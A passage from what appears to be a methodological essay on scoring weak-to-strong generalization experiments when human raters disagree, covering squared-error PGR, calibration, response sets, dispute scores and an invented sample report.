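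These results assume squared error and a linear student, one for which training on a mixture of labels gives the same mixture of the separately trained students. The linearity assumption holds for a linear layer on top of a frozen model but not for ordinary fine-tuning, and all the experiments use synthetic data. The formula for the number of labels may therefore not apply to language models. The impossibility result depends less on these assumptions, because a method that worked for every student would have to work for this simple one.

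The results also assume that a true score exists and that trusted labels equal it on average. A contested item can meet this condition if the target is the share of people who say "yes". On the haircut question, a random rater says "yes" 60% of the time, so the votes average to the target. The experimenter still has to choose the population. If half the votes come from a group that is 60% "yes" and half from a group that is 20% "yes", the average is 40%, which describes neither group.

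If the target is instead whether the lie was really wrong, the votes may have no true score to average out to. More votes would then measure opinion more precisely without showing which side was right. A trusted label is enough to check an override on a hard item like 3,599, but a contested item may have no correct answer to use as a label.

### Learning when to trust the weak supervisor

A trained model could extend a small set of trusted labels to many more items. Uzunoğlu and colleagues do this with trust scores, counting a weak label as correct if it matches the gold label. For chess puzzles, the gold label is the best move listed in the answer key.

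They checked this definition on the chess puzzles, where a strong chess program, Stockfish, could act as the reviewer. They took moves that had high trust scores but were wrong according to the answer key, and had Stockfish compare them with the key's moves. The weak model's move was often the stronger one. About 5% of the labels they selected for training differed from the key. When they replaced these with the key's moves, all four students did worse, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. The differences are small, but they suggest that some of the moves that differed from the key were good.

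This notion of a correct label works for chess because the program can evaluate a move without using the key. Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose chess for this check because their other tasks had no such evaluator, and neither do moral questions. On the haircut question, a high trust score would mean only that the supervisor probably agrees with the dataset's raters. A student that overrode the label would be disagreeing with those raters, which is not necessarily an error.

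One possible remedy is to train the trust function on blind-review verdicts so that it could predict separately whether the weak label is right and whether both answers are defensible. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it would probably require many more reviewed items than estimating a rate does. Uzunoğlu and colleagues call for research into whether trust filtering suppresses particular ideological viewpoints, which is a more serious risk on contested items than in chess.

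### Whether expert review is just another opinion

Expert reviewers can give reasons that show one answer rests on a mistake, and other people can check those reasons. If the reviewers only voted, they would largely be replacing the crowd's opinion with their own.

Nahum and colleagues provide some evidence that reasons matter. Two experts judged whether texts were consistent with their sources, on items where language models had disagreed with the original label. The experts saw neither the original labels nor the models' answers. They agreed on 75.7% of the items at first and on 93.2% after discussing their differences. In 69.3% of the changes, an expert switched from "consistent" to "inconsistent", typically because the other had noticed a discrepancy, which anyone can confirm by reading the source.

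The published rates imply that the experts sided with the models on about 84 of 182 disagreements (46%). Their rate of agreement with the models ranged from 28% on a paraphrase dataset to 62% on a dialogue dataset.

This evidence has weaknesses. Both experts were among the researchers, and people in a discussion may agree because one of them gives way. Exchanging written reasons anonymously, as in step 4 above, should reduce the pressure to give way.

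An experimenter can test the objection by having a second panel review the same items. If people are evenly divided and each panel reports its members' opinions, the two panels will agree only about half the time, whereas if the first panel found real mistakes, the second should nearly always confirm them. Li and colleagues measured agreement between their human reviewer and a language model on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.81 on HaluEval and 0.74 on JudgeBench, but only 0.29 on RewardBench, where the question is which reply is better. The objection is therefore strongest for preferences. If two panels still disagree after reading each other's reasons, a new gold label would be just another opinion, so the experimenter should record the override as defensible and mark the item as contested.

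## Scoring and reporting a student on contested items

The following procedure shows how well a student answered the contested items, which a single PGR for a whole test set doesn't. It needs little beyond the ratings the experimenter collected to sort the items.

1. Before training, write down the target for each kind of item. This is the gold label for clear and hard items and the corrected label for mislabeled ones. For contested items, it is the human split or whatever other target suits the student's intended use.
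2. Score agreed items (clear, hard and corrected ones) separately from contested items, and state how many there are of each.
3. On contested items, add a score that depends on the student's confidence.
4. Compare that score with what a student would get by answering 0.50 every time.
5. Give an interval for every PGR, and leave out any PGR whose gap could be zero.

The experimenter has to choose the target before seeing the results. Otherwise they can pick whichever target makes the student look better, since the same answer can succeed on one target and fail on another. Suppose a student answers 0.99 on the haircut question, where 60% of people say "yes". That answer is nearly perfect if the target is the majority's answer, but badly overconfident if the target is the share of people who say "yes".

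### Separate scores for agreed and contested items

Separate scores have a precedent in content moderation research. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested models on 300 posts that TikTok had removed, using five yes/no questions that people had answered about each post. On the two questions with high agreement, they compared the models with the majority vote. On the other three, they measured the squared difference between a model's average answer and the proportion of people who said "yes".

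The two kinds of score ranked some models differently. Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters recognized political posts equally well. People disagreed more about whether a post was intolerant, and on that question the larger model had a squared error of 0.31, compared with 0.17 for the smaller one. The largest Qwen model, however, did best in its family on four of the six measures for disputed questions. Still, the Gemma result suggests that a strong ceiling could be further from the human split than its weak supervisor is, which would make PGR on the contested items meaningless.

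Ruiz and colleagues sorted whole questions rather than individual posts, so their disputed group includes posts that everyone judged the same way. A weak-to-strong experimenter should sort item by item.

### PGR on squared error

Squared error is a convenient score for contested items because disagreement among raters cancels out of the PGR. Let p be the human split, f a model's probability of "yes", and y the label from one random rater (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). Then

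expected (f − y)² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term, which was 0.21 for the cake item, doesn't contain f, so it is the same for the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling. Lower error is better, so PGR becomes

squared-error PGR = (weak error − student error) / (weak error − ceiling error)

and p(1 − p) disappears from both differences. What remains is each model's squared distance from the human split.

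Here is how it works for the haircut question, with a 60–40 split:

| Model | Probability of "yes" | Accuracy | Expected squared error against one rater | Squared distance from the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 0.90 | 60% | 0.3300 | 0.0900 |
| Student | 0.99 | 60% | 0.3921 | 0.1521 |
| Ceiling | 0.75 | 60% | 0.2625 | 0.0225 |

All three models favor "yes", so PGR on accuracy is undefined (zero divided by zero). On squared error it is (0.0900 − 0.1521) / (0.0900 − 0.0225) = −0.92, because the ceiling's error is 0.0675 lower than the weak supervisor's and the student's is 0.0621 higher.

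*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines PGR similarly in a theoretical study of weak-to-strong generalization. It measures error as squared distance from the true function behind the labels, excluding random noise in the labels. On a contested item, the human split takes the place of that true function.

One rater per item is enough to estimate both differences in this PGR without bias. The difference between two models' squared errors is (w − y)² − (s − y)² = (w − s)(w + s − 2y), where w and s are now the two models' probabilities and y is the rater's vote. This is linear in y, so random votes give the right difference on average. Majority votes do not, because they change the target.

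More raters make the estimate more precise and let the experimenter report how far each model's prediction is from p, the proportion of the rater population who would say "yes". If k raters answer an item and a proportion m say "yes", the squared difference between the prediction and m exceeds the squared difference between the prediction and p by p(1 − p)/k on average. Subtracting m(1 − m)/(k − 1) corrects this.

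### When squared-error PGR misleads

With few items, a handful of votes can change the result completely. If the haircut question were the only item and five people rated it, there would be a 26% chance that four of them said "yes". The estimated PGR would then be −3.48 instead of −0.92. There would be an 8% chance that all five said "yes", which would make the weak supervisor look better than the ceiling.

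A poor rater pool causes an error that more ratings from the same pool can't fix. Suppose the experimenter recruits unusually strict people, 85% of whom say the lie was wrong. The weak supervisor's 0.90 is then closer to 0.85 than the ceiling's 0.75 is, however many of these people answer. Experimenters should therefore report who their raters were and how they recruited them.

The measure is also wrong if the target is something other than the human split. On the conjecture that divides mathematicians 70–30, a student that finds a counterexample and correctly answers 0.01 has a squared distance of 0.48 from the split. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that scores based on the human distribution don't measure the quality of decisions. Suppose a safety filter should block replies scored 0.20 or higher. On the fasting reply, which 30% of raters call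 harmful, an answer of 0.19 is closer to the split than 0.45 but would let the reply through. For a filter, the experimenter should also report the cost of the resulting decisions.

### Letting raters mark every defensible answer

The human split doesn't show how many raters thought both answers were defensible, because each rater had to choose "yes" or "no". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* compares this "forced choice" with "response sets", in which raters mark every answer they consider reasonable.

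The following three groups of 100 people would all split 60–40 on the haircut question if they had to choose:

| Group | Only "yes" is defensible | Only "no" is defensible | Both are defensible | Mark "yes" | Mark "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes a side | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 40% |
| Some accept both answers | 45 | 25 | 30 | 75% | 55% |
| Everyone accepts both answers | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% | 100% |

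In the second group, the 30 people who accept both answers split evenly when forced to choose. In the third, they split 60–40. The researchers prove that an experimenter can't tell from forced choices which group they have, unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers seem reasonable. One solution is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to choose it whenever they could defend both "yes" and "no".

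The researchers had commercial models grade items from 11 tasks in both forced-choice and response-set formats and compared the grades with human ratings. They selected the best grader by each of several agreement measures, then tested how well it filtered outputs and estimated how common a property such as toxicity was. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices. But when filtering decisions were compared with people's response sets, it did 30% worse than Mistral Small, which ranked seventh of eight on forced-choice agreement. The final version of the paper, which tests nine models, reports that standard validation can select a grader that performs as much as 31% worse. This is the figure to cite, although other versions give 30% or 34%.

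These percentages depend on an assumption about the raters. The human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated response sets by varying the chance that someone who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. The best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as response sets until this chance reached about 20–30%. The size of the problem in a new dataset is therefore uncertain until its raters give both forced-choice and response-set ratings. In the experiments, about 100 such pairs were enough to correct most of the error.

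The same idea should work for weak-to-strong experiments, though nobody seems to have tested it. The experimenter could replace each contested item with two questions, "Is 'yes' defensible?" and "Is 'no' defensible?", and put both to all three models. The targets for the second group above would be 0.75 and 0.55. PGR could then be calculated as before, using the sum of the squared errors on the two questions. This takes more rater effort than a forced choice, but it distinguishes a student that predicts disagreement among people from one that predicts most people would accept either answer.

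### Calibration when raters disagree

The usual version of calibration error penalizes a student for matching the human split, even though it seems like another natural score for confidence. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, using the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, which has 100 ratings per item. They imagined a perfect predictor that gives the human split for every item. Its top answer always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is 75%, which gives it a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary language model, had an error of 0.14 and so looked better calibrated than the perfect predictor.

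Trained models show the same reversal. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained one model on majority labels from ChaosNLI and another on the split of human labels for each item. The model trained on majority labels had the lower calibration error when measured against majority labels (0.036 versus 0.098), but the model trained on the splits had the lower error when measured against the splits (0.031 versus 0.090).

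Reducing calibration error, the standard measure, can also achieve little on contested items. Baan and colleagues adjusted RoBERTa's overall confidence with temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's raw scores by one constant. Calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance from the human split fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The model gave fewer badly wrong probabilities, but also fewer that matched the split almost exactly.

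Baan and colleagues recommend comparing the model's predictions with the split in human labels item by item. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) likewise does not use the standard measure as its main test, and it reports results separately for items with and without human disagreement.

For a yes/no item, the distance Baan and colleagues use is the absolute difference between the model's probability and the split. This works well with 100 ratings but not with one. Against a single random rater on the haircut question, the expected absolute difference is 0.6(1 − f) + 0.4f, which is lowest when f is 1, so a student that answers 0.99 would score better on average than one that answers 0.60. Squared error doesn't have this problem, so it is safer when ratings are scarce.

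Raters also make mistakes, which calls for a different correction. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, assume that each item has one true answer and that each rater has fixed error rates. Suppose a student gives many hard items a probability of 0.70 and the true answer is "yes" for exactly 70% of them. A rater says "yes" to 80% of the items where that is true and to 10% of the others. This rater will say "yes" to 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10% = 59% of the items, so the student looks overconfident by 11 points. The correction is

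(observed rate − false "yes" rate) / (true "yes" rate − false "yes" rate) = (0.59 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.70

The experimenter can estimate the raters' error rates from the patterns of agreement among three or more raters, if the raters make their mistakes independently. Hanada and Futami tested this on four tabular datasets with simulated raters. Adjusting the predictions group by group to match corrected labels reduced the average calibration error from between 0.06 and 0.11 to between 0.01 and 0.02. Adjusting them to match the raters' average votes increased the error on three datasets and hardly changed it on the fourth.

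A test on photographs shows why the method is unsuitable for contested items. The model had to tell animals from vehicles, and three people had labeled each photograph. Adjusting the model's predictions to match their average votes reduced its calibration error against those votes from 0.028 to 0.005, but increased its error against the original labels. The method did the opposite, increasing the error against the votes and reducing it against the original labels.

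For the animal photographs, the original labels are the better standard because a photograph either shows an animal or doesn't. On the haircut question, the experimenter may want the student to predict the average vote. Correcting that average would treat one side of the dispute as mistaken, and people on that side tend to agree with each other for reasons the method doesn't account for. The correction is useful for items that have an agreed answer but careless raters.

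### Crediting "undecided" without rewarding constant hedging

A student that answers 0.50 to everything will score well on contested items simply because the votes are close to even. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments with unstated parts in tweets, warns of this. A constant answer of 0.50 can never have a squared error above 0.25, since no proportion of human votes is more than 0.50 away from it. All six of Ruiz and colleagues' models had errors between 0.26 and 0.38 on whether a post was mainly meant to entertain, so a constant 0.50 would have beaten them all.

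A student that always hedges scores worse on items that people agree about, so the experimenter can detect constant hedging by checking scores on both clear and contested items. Kohli tested a mild form of it called label smoothing, which mixes every training label with an even split. On the third of items with the most disagreement, heavy smoothing brought the model slightly closer to people than training on the human splits did (a divergence of 0.143 against 0.167, where lower is better). But on the clearest third, its divergence was more than twice as large (0.265 against 0.121).

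Kohli also measured whether models were more uncertain about the items that people disagreed on. The correlation was 0.64 after training on human splits and between 0.45 and 0.49 at every level of smoothing. About 10 ratings per training item gave most of the improvement in matching the splits, but the improvement in correlation took 20 to 50.

Even on contested items alone, it is possible to separate knowledge from hedging if the splits are uneven. Suppose half of the items split 70–30 in favor of "yes" and half 70–30 in favor of "no". One student always answers 0.50. Another answers 0.90 on the first half and 0.10 on the second. Both are 0.20 away from the split on every item, so both have a squared distance of 0.04. Kohli uses a standard way of dividing squared error that distinguishes them:

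squared distance = miscalibration − resolution + variance of the splits

Resolution measures how well a model's answers separate items with different splits. The variance of the splits is 0.04 for both students. The hedging student has no miscalibration and no resolution. The other student scores 0.04 on both, so its answers lean the same way as people's on every item, but too strongly.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the labels in a dataset vary a lot, no metric, even one based on the human split, can reliably distinguish an expert from someone who labels at random. This seems right for experts who must give a single answer. But on an evenly split item, a student that answers 0.50 has a squared distance of 0 from the human split, while one that answers 0 or 1 at random has 0.25. An evenly split item still can't distinguish a student that recognizes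 the dispute from one that always hedges.

An explicit "undecided" answer is as ambiguous as a label near 50%. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) raises this problem for models' predictions in general. The experimenter can avoid it by offering two options, "informed people disagree" and "I cannot tell". Only "informed people disagree" should earn credit on contested items.

A simple score for that option is

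dispute score = proportion of contested items marked − proportion of agreed items marked

A student scores 0 if it marks every item (100% − 100%) or no items (0% − 0%), and its expected score is also 0 if it marks items at random. A student that marks 130 of 200 contested items and 40 of 800 agreed ones scores 65% − 5% = 60 points.

On agreed items, either form of "undecided" should count as half a right answer, the expected score of a random guess. Hedging then lowers the student's accuracy whenever it could have done better than chance. If a weak supervisor scores 70% on agreed items and the ceiling is 95%, a student that always hedges scores 50% and has a PGR of −0.80. The agreed and contested items should also cover similar topics, because otherwise a student could get a high dispute score by marking every item that mentions politics as disputed.

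### A sample report

The following invented report is for a test set with 800 agreed items and 200 contested ones. Ten raters answered each contested item, and their split is the target. To keep the arithmetic simple, half of these items split 70–30 for "yes" and half 70–30 for "no". On the first half, the weak supervisor answers 0.85, the student 0.95 and the ceiling 0.75. On the second half, they answer 0.15, 0.05 and 0.25. The experimenter asked about disputes in a separate question.

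| Measure | Weak | Student | Ceiling | PGR (95% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 800 agreed items (80%) | 70% | 85% | 95% | 0.60 (0.53 to 0.67) | The student recovered more than half of the gap on items with a right answer |
| Accuracy, 200 contested items (20%) | 70% | 70% | 70% | Undefined | All three models take the majority's side |
| Squared distance from the split, contested items | 0.0225 | 0.0625 | 0.0025 | −2.0 (−2.2 to −1.8) | The student is more overconfident than its supervisor |
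| Dispute score, all items | 5 points | 60 points | 54 points | Not calculated | The student recognizes most disputes when asked |
| Accuracy, all 1,000 items | 70% | 82% | 90% | 0.60 (0.53 to 0.67) | Useful only for comparison with other studies |

The accuracy intervals assume that the student is right on every item its supervisor gets right, and that the ceiling is right on every item the student gets right. The interval for squared error accounts only for random variation in which raters answered. With one rater per item, it would widen to between −2.6 and −1.4. Real models' errors vary more from item to item, so an experimenter should compute the interval by resampling items.

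A constant answer of 0.50 would have a squared distance of 0.04 from the human split on the contested items. The student does worse, at 0.0625, even though it favors the majority answer every time. Dividing all its raw scores by about 3.5 would turn 0.95 into 0.70 and match the human split exactly. But it would also lower a correct answer on a hard item from 0.95 to 0.70, making the student underconfident there.

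The dispute scores suggest that a better remedy would be training that lowers the student's confidence only on the items it marks as disputed. This is reasonable to try because the student recognizes disputes well above chance, with a score of 60 points (interval about 53 to 67). The supervisor's score of 5 points could be chance (interval about −1 to 11), so the student probably didn't learn to recognize disputes from the weak labels.

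The last row has the same PGR as the first because the three models give the same answers to every contested item. Reporting only that row would have hidden the student's overconfidence.
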